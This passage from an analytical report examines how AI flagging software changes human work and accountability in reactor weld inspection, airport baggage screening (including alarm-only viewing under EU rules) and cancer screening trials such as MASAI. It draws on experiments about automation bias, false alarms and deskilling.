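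As with the weld inspector, how much responsibility the analysts fairly bear depends on whether they had time and reason to look at the unflagged data. Ringhals gave them access to all the data. But the plant introduced the software to reduce the hours they spent reading, and opening every unflagged image would have cancelled that benefit. EPRI Journal does not report how much unflagged data the analysts read in the second outage.

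Some inspectors already work with less discretion. According to Trueflaw's presentation, when the testing company Dekra inspects hollow axles with ultrasound, software marks possible flaws and the inspector looks only at those. Dekra has worked this way since 2019. This is similar to the alarm-only viewing planned for some baggage checkpoints.

In either setting, it would help if the inspection report stated the software version, the share of data flagged and the parts the analyst read in full. The signature would then cover work the analyst had actually done, and an unusual flag rate would be on record for the next inspection.

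### Certifying people who supervise software

According to Recommended Practice 13, little changes for the inspectors themselves. ENIQ argues that, to them, frozen machine-learning software is like any other automated analysis software with a version number. Kinsey, president of ASNT Certification Services, which certifies inspectors, disagrees in *Certifying the Human in the Age of the Algorithm*, writing in 2026 that existing certificates assume a technician who interprets the data directly. A technician who checks software needs to question its output, understand how it fails, recognise suspicious results and know when to override it.

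Kinsey's argument about prescreening is more convincing than ENIQ's. An analyst who judges flagged signals still needs the traditional skills, which a conventional examination can test. Deciding when to distrust a missing flag is a separate skill, and current tests may never require it. In the qualification process that EPRI proposed in 2022, the test ends in failure if the software misses a single flaw, so the analyst never faces an unflagged flaw. The order of events at Ringhals had the same effect. This approach tests the software well, but it doesn't test whether an analyst would notice the software's errors.

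An examination could remove some correct flags and check whether candidates still find the flaws. It would have to give them a reason to look, such as an unusually high flag rate, poor data quality or a neighbouring signal that suggests a crack. Otherwise, candidates would learn to reread everything in the examination and go back to relying on the flags at work. To set such a test, the plant would also have to decide how much unflagged data it expects analysts to read. Analysts might still lose the skill to read that data after years of looking mainly at flags, a problem researchers have studied more closely in medicine.

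ASNT does not plan to certify the AI systems themselves, which Kinsey leaves to developers and standards bodies. In January 2026, ASNT met two other standards organisations, ASTM and the American Welding Society, in Miami, and a second round of public comment opened on a standard for AI in nondestructive testing. Kinsey also asks who would be responsible if AI contributed to a wrong call: the developer, the equipment supplier, the technician who accepted the output, or the scheme that certified the technician. If the industry does not decide, he expects the courts to do so. ASNT is still considering whether to add questions about AI to its existing examinations or create a separate qualification for technicians who mainly supervise automated systems.

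## X-ray screening of cabin baggage

The analysts at Ringhals could open the parts of a recording that the software had not flagged, but at an airport checkpoint with alarm-only viewing, a screener sees the X-ray image of a bag only if the software raises an alarm. EU rules have allowed this arrangement since 2023, and in 2026 two products passed the common European tests for such software.

### What screeners and their software look for

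A screener views X-ray images of passengers' bags and decides whether each bag could contain a gun, a knife, a bomb or another prohibited item. Many airports allow 15 seconds per image. If something looks suspicious, the bag goes to secondary screening, where a colleague opens it or tests it for traces of explosives. European rules require a break of at least ten minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous viewing.

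Two kinds of software help screeners inspect X-ray images of cabin baggage. Explosives detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB) look for suspicious materials and mark the area on the image. Automated prohibited items detection systems (APIDS) are newer and use deep learning to recognise objects such as pistols and blades by their shape. A homemade bomb can take almost any shape, so its material is the better clue. Shape is more useful for finding a knife, because many harmless things are made of the same metal.

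CASRA, a Swiss research centre that also makes software for airports, surveyed ten APIDS suppliers for its *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023). The Swiss aviation authority funded the project. The software usually draws a coloured box around the suspicious object within a few seconds. Most suppliers' software does not display its confidence level or the suspected type of weapon by default. Suppliers that disclosed their performance reported detection rates above 80%, and often above 90%, for almost all types of item, with slightly higher rates for guns than for knives. Their false-alarm rates ranged from almost 0% to 10%.

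These figures are three years old, and each supplier used its own set of items, so they cannot show which product is better. CASRA's description of the errors is less dated. Software misses objects that lie at an awkward angle or behind dense material, and it can mistake a bag's metal support for a knife. Computed tomography (CT), which builds a three-dimensional image, reduces the problems of angle and overlap but has lower spatial resolution.

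The suppliers told CASRA that they needed hundreds or thousands of images to teach the software one category of item. Some merged pictures of weapons into images of harmless bags, much as the developers at Ringhals inserted virtual flaws into recordings. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) reports that training data is still scarce, particularly for gun parts, which smugglers can spread over several bags. 3D-printed weapons add to the difficulty because their materials and designs look different in a scan. The programme also notes that outsiders have struggled to verify suppliers' claims.

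### What passed the European tests in 2026

The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) runs a common evaluation of security equipment and publishes lists of the equipment that has passed. Its list of automated prohibited items detection systems (APIDS), updated on 28 July (ECAC, 2026), has two entries. Both meet only Standard 1 of the three EU standards for this software.

| Software | Scanner | Date of first listing | Listed versions |
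|---|---|---|---|
| SeeTrue | Analogic ConneCT and Rapiscan 920CT | 7 January 2026 | 41.11.0 |
| Smiths Detection | HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX | 10 April 2026 | 20-72-11 and 20-78-41 |

Explosives detection is much more established. The equivalent list for EDSCB, which ECAC (2025) published the previous September, ran to 31 pages. Individual countries had also approved APIDS earlier. The Netherlands approved Smiths Detection's algorithm in October 2024 (Bielby, 2024) and SeeTrue's in April 2025.

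Each entry covers a particular scanner, software version and set of trays, just as the Swedish qualification covered one frozen model. Some changes do not need a new entry. In May, for example, ECAC's evaluation managers endorsed a change to the Smiths configuration after judging that it did not affect detection. The list gives no hit rates or false-alarm rates, so an airport's passengers can find out that the software passed, but not how many knives it can miss and still pass. There is a good reason to keep that number secret, since a smuggler could use it.

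The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), which has applied since 1 April 2023, permits alarm-only viewing. ECAC's list does not mention the practice. Where an airport uses ordinary X-ray equipment, a screener must view each image. Where it uses explosives detection equipment, each image must be "viewed by the screener or analysed by automated prohibited items detection (APID) software", so a screener does not have to view every image.

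Both companies sell their products on this basis. SeeTrue calls the arrangement "Image on Alarm Only", and Smiths Detection (2026) promises "true alarm-only viewing" to airports that want to increase throughput. Passenger Terminal Today, a trade magazine, says the Smiths product is meant to let operators bypass routine image review. In the magazine's *SeeTrue receives certification for its automated prohibited items detection software*, SeeTrue's side predicted higher throughput "with less headcount". These claims about speed and staffing are the vendors' own, and inclusion on ECAC's list does not confirm them.

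SeeTrue's software has since met the US Transportation Security Administration's detection standard too. HSToday's *SeeTrue's AI Screening Automation Software Achieves TSA Certification* describes the software as showing its results on the operator's screen, so a screener could still view every bag.

### The decision the screener no longer makes

Under alarm-only viewing, screeners do not see the image of a bag that raises no alarm, so no person decides that the bag is safe to take on board. This also removes a safeguard. EU rules require the airport to reject a bag or screen it again if a screener cannot determine whether it contains a prohibited article. A screener who sees the image can have such a doubt about an odd bundle of wires, even if it matches nothing on a list of weapons.

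Besides alarm-only viewing, there are two other common ways to divide the work. In on-screen alarm resolution, the screener looks at the marked area and decides whether the alarm is correct. In what researchers call automated decision, every bag with an alarm goes straight to secondary screening.

| Arrangement | Bag without an alarm | Bag with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| On-screen alarm resolution | The screener views the image and decides | The screener views the image and decides |
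| Automated decision on alarms | The screener views the image and decides | The bag goes to secondary screening |
| Alarm-only viewing | The software clears the bag | The screener or secondary screening resolves the alarm |

Screeners cannot dismiss an alarm under automated decision, and they cannot question a clearance under alarm-only viewing. Both count as letting the machine decide, so evidence for automated decision is easily mistaken for evidence for alarm-only viewing.

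EU rules treat APIDS alarms and explosives alarms differently. The screener may resolve an APIDS alarm on their own judgement. After an explosives alarm, the airport must screen the bag again by another method, unless the equipment dates from before July 2023 and works without APIDS. So in a new alarm-only lane, where bags that trigger no alarm pass, no screener decides from the image alone whether a bag contains explosives. Screeners there judge images only for the guns, knives and other items that APIDS has marked.

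### Screeners who ignore true alarms

Most of the research predates these certifications and concerns explosives detection on older scanners. Real bombs are so rare that almost all explosives alarms at a checkpoint are false. In a simulation published in 2020, Swiss researchers varied the quality of the alarms that 122 professional screeners received. When the system flagged 20% of harmless bags and 30% of its alarms were correct, the screeners showed a cry-wolf effect, ignoring about half of the true alarms on targets that were hard to see.

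The aid helped only a little where the screeners were already good without it, but where they were worse, a system that separated threats from harmless objects well helped them a lot. The researchers concluded that a system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness, and that screeners need clear instructions on how to respond once PPV drops below 0.5.

A later experiment shows that accuracy can be misleading. For *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) recruited 100 screeners and excluded two whose identification numbers had been mixed up. They hid guns, knives and bombs inside laptops and other electrical devices. One group saw the devices in separate trays without an aid. A second group saw the same trays with a simulated explosives detection system for cabin baggage (EDSCB), and a third had the same aid but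 saw the devices inside packed bags.

The aid detected 75% of the bombs and had a false-alarm rate of 9%. It classified 90% of the images correctly, but most of its alarms were false. Only 16 of the 384 test images contained bombs, so it gave 12 correct alarms and about 33 false ones, a PPV of roughly 27%.

The aid helped screeners find more bombs when the devices were in trays. When the devices were inside bags, screeners ignored many alarms and missed many bombs. They also missed most of the bombs that the aid had not marked, which Huegli and colleagues attribute to relying too much on the absence of an alarm. The screeners therefore trusted the aid too little when it raised an alarm and too much when it didn't. This is somewhat understandable, because most alarms are false and nearly all clearances are correct.

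This mattered in practice because many airports had bought such systems so that passengers could leave laptops in their bags. Leaving them in speeds up the queue but makes the images harder to read.

### Alarms that mark the wrong object

An explosives detection system can also raise an alarm on a harmless object in a bag that contains a knife somewhere else. Researchers call this a miscue. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of miscues on 112 screeners at an international airport (the paper's highlights give 115) and analysed the results of 99.

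Each screener judged 534 images, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. In every group, the simulated system correctly marked 48 of the bombs and gave 32 incorrect alarms. The groups differed only in which bags those incorrect alarms were on. In the first group, all 32 were on harmless bags. In the second, all 32 were miscues, meaning that the bag had a gun or knife elsewhere in the image. The third group had 16 of each.

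Screeners in both groups with miscues missed more knives than those in the group without, by about 8 percentage points. There was no such clear pattern for guns, which are larger and easier to recognise. Response times did not differ significantly, so the screeners had not simply rushed.

The third group did no better with knives than the second, although it saw only half as many miscues. Huegli and colleagues suggest that people who received only miscues learned that a wrong alarm meant a weapon elsewhere in the bag, and searched for it. Real screeners could not rely on this rule. The effects were mostly small, but nearly a quarter of the images contained a threat. The researchers expect miscues to do more damage at a real checkpoint, where threats are much rarer, though they did not test this.

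Telling people that the software makes mistakes may not be enough to prevent this. In *Some cues are more equal than others*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues gave half of 120 psychology students an explanation of why a baggage aid sometimes marks harmless objects. Those students took longer than the others and detected no more. They were novices looking at grey images, so professional training could work better than a short written explanation.

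The 2025 experiment's results were more encouraging for bombs. Screeners in all three groups found 90 to 93% of them, although the system marked only 75%. Even if the screeners accepted every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs that the system missed. Alarm-only viewing would have prevented them from finding any of those bombs and limited the hit rate to at most 75%.

In the 2022 experiment, by contrast, the screeners missed most of the unmarked bombs. The bombs were inside electronic devices, where wires and batteries look normal. Having a person look at unmarked bags therefore seems to help less when a bomb is well concealed than when it is fairly recognisable.

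### What the experiments say about letting the machine decide

After both experiments, the researchers recommended that every bag with an explosives alarm go to secondary screening. This solves the cry-wolf problem, because the screener can no longer dismiss a true alarm. It also makes a miscue useful, because a colleague who opens the bag after an alarm on a bottle of shampoo may find the knife.

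Searching every bag that sets off an alarm leads to more searches. The systems in the older research had false-alarm rates of 6 to 20%, which is why some countries let screeners resolve alarms on screen. Huegli and colleagues think an airport could search every bag with an alarm without extra staff if it used CT systems that detect at least 80% of explosives and raise false alarms on at most 5% of bags.

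But they also want screeners to keep checking the images for guns, knives and bombs, because the systems miss some bombs that people can see. The main experimental case for automated decision therefore comes with advice to have people look at bags without alarms, a step that alarm-only viewing removes. This advice does not settle whether the 2026 products still need that step, because the researchers tested screeners with an aid that detected only explosives. APIDS now covers the knives and guns that only the screeners were looking for.

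*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* comes closer to the new arrangement. It compared three kinds of alarm for subway security: a "danger" or "safe" label, a graded warning with four levels, and a version that showed people only the "danger" cases. The software was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time. Of 21 participants, 18 supplied usable data, which left six at each level of reliability.

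With the simple alarm, participants became better at telling threats from harmless images as the software's reliability rose. With the graded warning, they improved between 70 and 80% reliability but got worse at 90%, perhaps because degrees of doubt are distracting when the software is nearly always right. At 90%, participants put the most trust in the version that hid images.

The study recommends hiding images when reliability is high, but its evidence for this is weak. The researchers left that version out of their sensitivity analysis because hiding images changes the task. The recommendation therefore rests on how participants felt about it, and they could not have known about threats in images they never saw. With 30% of images containing a threat, software that detected 90% of them would have hidden three threats in every 100 images. Six people per level is also too few to establish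 much about the other two kinds of alarm.

There is still no direct evidence on how APIDS changes a professional's search. In 2025 CASRA ran an eye-tracking experiment to see how long screeners look at threats with and without APIDS. In its announcement, CASRA promises findings once the analysis is complete but gives none so far. Even good results would mostly concern screeners who see the image, and would be only indirect evidence about the bags that nobody views.

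### Testing people with threats that are not there

Airports use threat image projection (TIP) to estimate how many weapons their screeners miss, since counting the weapons they find cannot show this. The system adds a fictional threat, a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb, to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4% of bags. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the system immediately reveals whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the image again without it, since the bag could also contain a real threat.

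Showing screeners fictional threats is the best-known example of seeded testing, in which an organisation hides known cases among ordinary ones and counts how many people find. It also counters the prevalence effect by making targets less rare. Virtual cracks could have served the same purposes during the analysts' recheck at Ringhals.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined how reliable screeners' scores are. They analysed 1,199,838 events, each a single appearance of a fictional threat, from 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019. They paired each screener's events in order of time, randomly split each pair between two halves of the data, and checked whether screeners who scored well on one half also scored well on the other. They repeated the split 10,000 times.

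The correlation measures reliability, the share of the differences between scores that reflects real differences between people:

reliability = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

A score becomes more reliable with more events because easy and difficult images even out. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long should have a reliability of

k·r ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The airport's data followed this formula closely. In the first half-year, 93 events per person were enough for a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a rough indication or for comparing groups. A reliability of 0.9 required 357 events per person.

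About 100 events are therefore enough for a reliability of 0.7, but only while the test remains difficult. As the average hit rate rose above 90%, most screeners scored near the top and the differences between them shrank. By the last half-year, a reliability of 0.7 required 189 events. The screeners may have become better at their job or learned to recognise the images, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

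The EU requires extra training for screeners whose test scores fall below a threshold, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to those scores. The recommended reliability for such decisions is at least 0.8. In the last half-year, reaching that reliability took 324 events, and 82% of the screeners had seen fewer. An airport that used those scores to choose individuals for retraining would have chosen them partly by chance.

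Fictional threats also need to resemble real ones. The researchers compared screeners' hit rates on fictional threats with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners whose fictional-threat hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of detecting the item. But the overall hit rate in covert tests was 79%, lower than for the fictional threats, so a screener who scores 90% on fictional threats probably finds fewer than 90% of real weapons.

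The fictional threats cannot replace covert tests. Once the system reports that an image contains no fictional threat, a screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is harmless. Covert tests also assess manual searches and pat-downs, which projected images cannot do.

Alarm-only viewing makes covert tests even more important. If the system adds a fictional threat after the software has analysed the bag, the test covers only the screener, and if the bag raised no alarm, the screener never sees the image. To test the software with fictional threats, an airport would have to insert them before the analysis, and the result would depend on how realistic the altered scan was. A covert test with a real knife in a real bag avoids that problem and tests the scanner, the software and the people together.

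The airport in the study carried out about 300 usable covert tests a year. With a hit rate near 79%, that is enough to estimate the annual rate to within about 5 percentage points. A large drop in performance after a software change would show up in the results, but a gradual drop, or one limited to a particular kind of knife, could easily go unnoticed.

### The case for machine clearance and the case against

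The 79% hit rate is one of the better arguments for alarm-only viewing. The screeners in those covert tests viewed every image, without automated explosives detection, and missed about a fifth of the items. Suppose that APIDS found 90% of the same items and that screeners confirmed 90% of the correct alarms. The combined hit rate would be 81%, slightly above the screeners' 79%. If the software found only 85%, the combined rate would fall to 76.5%. The decision to adopt alarm-only viewing thus depends on the software's detection rate and the screeners' confirmation rate. An airport can measure both, but the public has no access to the software's detection rate.

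The saved attention could also improve the second rate. In Airport Industry-News' *Smiths Detection achieves certification for AI-driven baggage screening solution*, a director at the company says automation lets officers focus "where it matters most". This is plausible if the airport gives officers more time for each alarm. If it instead runs the lane with fewer people, as SeeTrue's talk of headcount suggests, each officer could be as rushed as before.

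Comparing alarm-only viewing with unaided screeners also makes it look somewhat better than it should. An airport that has bought APIDS could instead show its marks to screeners who still view every bag, which would give them a chance to find what the software missed. The miscue experiment suggests that marks can distract people from other objects, so the gain may be smaller than a simple calculation would predict. But where the software misses recognisable items, any second look that isn't very poor should catch some of them. The main objection to having screeners view every bag is the cost of their time.

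A second objection is that smugglers, unlike cracks in a reactor, adapt to the inspection. Two screeners will often disagree about a difficult bag, and the same screener may miss a knife on Monday and find it on Tuesday, but copies of the same software version tend to miss the same object in the same position every time. If someone finds a reliable way past the software, it may work at every airport that uses that version, and no screener will be looking at the images.

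New kinds of weapon make this worse. APIDS flags the items that its developers trained it to find. A screener who has never seen a 3D-printed gun may still wonder why a passenger is carrying a plastic tube with a spring in it. That advantage is hard to measure, and tired screeners with 15 seconds per bag may seldom use it, but alarm-only viewing removes it.

On this evidence, it would be sensible for screeners to keep viewing some images of bags without alarms, at least until airports have results from service. An airport could send a random sample of those images to a screener and put fictional threats in some of them. This would leave smugglers unsure whether a person would look at their bags. It would also keep screeners in practice, which they need because EU rules again require a screener to view every image if the APIDS software fails. The sample would not show how often the software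 misses real weapons, since even a large one would contain hardly any.

### Who answers for a threat that raised no alarm

The 2023 regulation requires screeners to resolve APIDS alarms, but it does not specify who is responsible when a weapon is missed because it triggered no alarm. As with the weld inspector under alarm-only viewing, it would be unfair to blame the screener for that miss. The screener can fairly be held responsible for how the alarms were handled, and for carrying on after noticing that the equipment was behaving strangely.

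When software clears a bag without anyone viewing the image, responsibility falls first on the organisation that runs the checkpoint, because it chose not to have the images viewed when the rules allowed either option. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) requires each piece of security equipment to be tested on site, and then tested routinely, often enough to reveal a fall in detection reasonably promptly. An operator that skipped those tests, or ran a software version that ECAC had not listed, would have little defence.

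If the operator did everything properly, the next question is whether those who set and applied the standard are responsible. Software can miss some weapons and still meet Standard 1. The authorities accepted the risk of misses within the permitted rate on behalf of passengers, who don't know how large that risk is. The manufacturer would be responsible for a defect, or for giving ECAC wrong information about the tested configuration. The EU AI Act adds little here, because it leaves most requirements for aviation security equipment to aviation law.

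In practice, the screener could still be blamed. At the airport in the fictional-threat study, screeners log in under their own names or numbers, and the quality team discusses each covert test with the people involved. In an alarm-only lane, the review of a failed test would first need to establish whether the software raised an alarm and whether anyone saw the image. Unless the airport stores both facts for every bag, its records will show only which screener was on duty when the weapon went through.

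## Cancer screening: trials of experts reading with AI

Cancer screening is much like inspection work, except that screening programmes later find out about many of their misses. A tumour that nobody noticed usually grows until it causes symptoms, and the diagnosis then goes into a cancer registry, whereas airport staff rarely find out which weapons went through their checkpoint. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how radiologists in breast screening interpret hundreds of X-ray images (mammograms) a week, most of them without any sign of cancer. As doctors, they are professionally accountable for what they overlook.

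Researchers have tested AI in randomised trials during routine medical care, but apparently not during reactor inspection or baggage screening. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, the strongest evidence of benefit comes from breast screening and colonoscopy.

### How the Swedish trial divided the reading

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) ran within Sweden's national screening programme from April 2021 to December 2022. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* describes it as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram (standard double reading). In the other group, radiologists used Transpara, a commercial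 AI system made by ScreenPoint Medical. Swedish public and charitable funds paid for the trial, and ScreenPoint provided technical support.

Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The table shows what the radiologists found among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues.

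| AI score | Women | Radiologists per mammogram | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The radiologists knew each examination's risk score before they opened the images. For scores of 8 and above, the software could mark suspicious areas, but the radiologists first read the images without the marks and then switched them on. They could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two colleagues. The software gave the riskiest 1% of examinations a special flag, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women for further tests unless the flag was an obvious false positive. A radiologist made every decision to recall or clear a woman.

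At least one person looked at every mammogram, unlike under alarm-only viewing. The software determined whether a second person also looked, and 92% of the women had only one human reader. In both groups, the double reading was not independent because the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as is usual in that region.

Many designers of AI tools try to keep the software's opinion from influencing the expert. Lång and colleagues wanted to use that influence, through the prevalence effect. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew that cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew that it was fairly likely.

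### More cancers from fewer readings

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which are cancers that the screening missed and doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

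| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (hit rate) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9 to 51%), and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group did not have more of the low-grade early cancers least likely ever to cause harm.

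Although radiologists found more cancers overall with AI, they found fewer invasive lobular cancers, 31 compared with 40 without it. Chance could explain the difference, but these tumours can look subtle on a mammogram, and a large overall gain could easily hide a weakness in detecting one type of cancer.

The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women with the special flag, despite the instruction. Among the first 40,000 women, the software gave 490 this flag and the radiologists recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have sent another 301 women for further tests.

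Lång and colleagues concluded from the unchanged false-positive rate that the scores and marks had not caused harmful automation bias. A steady false-positive rate suggests that radiologists were not accepting bad flags, but it can't show whether a low score led them to overlook a cancer. In earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, only 45% of interval cancers had scored 10, so more than half of such cancers would go to a single radiologist who had just seen a lower score.

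### What the interval cancers settle

Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because they would reveal such misses. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided in advance to accept reading with AI if there were at most 20% more interval cancers with it than without. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so its upper end was just below the limit of 1.20.

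The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. A difference of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). Lund University nevertheless announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening* and listed reductions of 16% in invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and 27% in aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). The counts are correct, but Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptive.

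The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it overstates how many dangerous misses the software prevented. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338 ÷ 420 with AI and 262 ÷ 355 without. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 65 more diagnoses. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but lowered the number of interval cancers by only 11. Most of the other 65 were probably cancers that the next screening round would have caught, and some may never have caused harm. Later rounds should make the proportions clearer. Finding a slow cancer two years earlier can still help the patient.

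MASAI tested one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and radiologists at a single clinic, most of them highly experienced, did all the reading. The trial compared two complete working arrangements, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the scores, the marks or the extra attention to high-risk images. Hernström and colleagues mention two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, that combined AI with a single radiologist's reading and found only 4 to 5% more cancers than double reading. They suggest that MASAI's larger gain may be due to a difference in software quality or to showing radiologists the AI's results while they read. But in ScreenTrustCAD, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, AI acted as an independent third reader alongside two radiologists who could not see its results, and the three together still did better than conventional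 double reading.

MASAI also changed who is responsible for a missed cancer. For most women, one radiologist now makes a decision that two used to share. Holding that radiologist responsible is much fairer than it would be under alarm-only viewing, because they see the whole image and can recall anyone. But the programme shows them a low score so that they will expect no cancer. If that expectation causes a miss, the people who designed and approved the arrangement share the responsibility.

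### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

Radiologists in MASAI used software that was mostly right. In an experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested what can happen when the software is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

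With correct suggestions, the radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, gives these figures for wrong suggestions:

| Experience | Correct category after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more often than the right one. A radiologist can choose the wrong category and still send the patient for further tests, so the figures don't mean that they would have missed half of the cancers. The figures also compare accuracy after wrong advice with accuracy after correct advice. Correct advice may itself raise accuracy, so the drop from unaided reading could be smaller.

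Experts do not always follow bad advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined scans of blood vessels in the brain, some with false AI findings of an aneurysm (a bulge in a vessel wall). Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these cases as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with the false findings. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Each figure comes from only 30 ratings, too few to conclude that long experience makes a reader immune. A false mark, unlike a missing one, also gives an expert something definite to examine and reject.

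AI can also affect how confident people are in their judgements. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing the AI's output. When they kept the same BI-RADS category and changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. A colleague could mistake the trainee's new certainty for a second opinion, although the trainee may have noticed nothing new in the image.

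### Colonoscopy on days without AI

These experiments test how experts respond to advice they are shown. A separate worry is that working with AI makes experts worse at working without it.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Across 20 randomised trials, AI raised this rate by about 8 percentage points.

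Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. Because the clinics were in a trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and the 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they had practised for nearly 28 years on average.

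The doctors were the same before and after the clinics introduced AI, but the later patients were slightly younger, more of them were men, and they had come for somewhat different reasons, which the clinics had not recorded for more than a third of them. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But statistical adjustment cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded, and the study had no comparison clinics without AI, where the rate might have fallen as well. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

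The doctors found practically the same number of advanced adenomas, which matter most for preventing cancer, before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may have kept the skill but searched less patiently because they were used to a screen that highlighted anything suspicious. Either way, the result would be the same for a patient examined without AI, but a bad habit is probably easier to correct than a lost skill.

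A larger study found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
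|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Pedersen and colleagues had expected this gain to last after they removed the software, but almost none of it did once they adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' performance did not change.

The Norwegian result weakens the Polish finding but doesn't refute it. The confidence interval for experienced Norwegian doctors allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors also got no measurable benefit from the software, so they may never have relied on it much. Finally, the Norwegian doctors stopped using the software altogether, while the Polish doctors alternated between working with and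 without it. Doctors may make less effort without the software if they expect to have it back soon.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* was more optimistic, calling a study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal". The evidence that experienced doctors lose skill is suggestive but limited, and the experiments in which AI made wrong suggestions give stronger grounds for concern.

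### How a programme can improve while its experts get worse

A screening programme can achieve a good overall result, like MASAI's, even if its experts are bad at catching the software's errors. Suppose the screened population has 1,000 cancers and the software marks 800 of them.

| | Of the 800 cancers the software marks | Of the 200 it misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone finds | 650 | 100 | 750 |
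| Radiologist with software finds | 740 | 60 | 800 |

With the software, the radiologist finds 50 more cancers overall. But of the cancers the software misses, the radiologist now finds only 30%, down from 50%. The programme still gains because the software misses relatively few. In symbols, if the software marks a share *a* of the cancers, and the radiologist finds a share *m* of the marked ones and *u* of the unmarked ones, then:

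overall hit rate = a·m + (1 − a)·u

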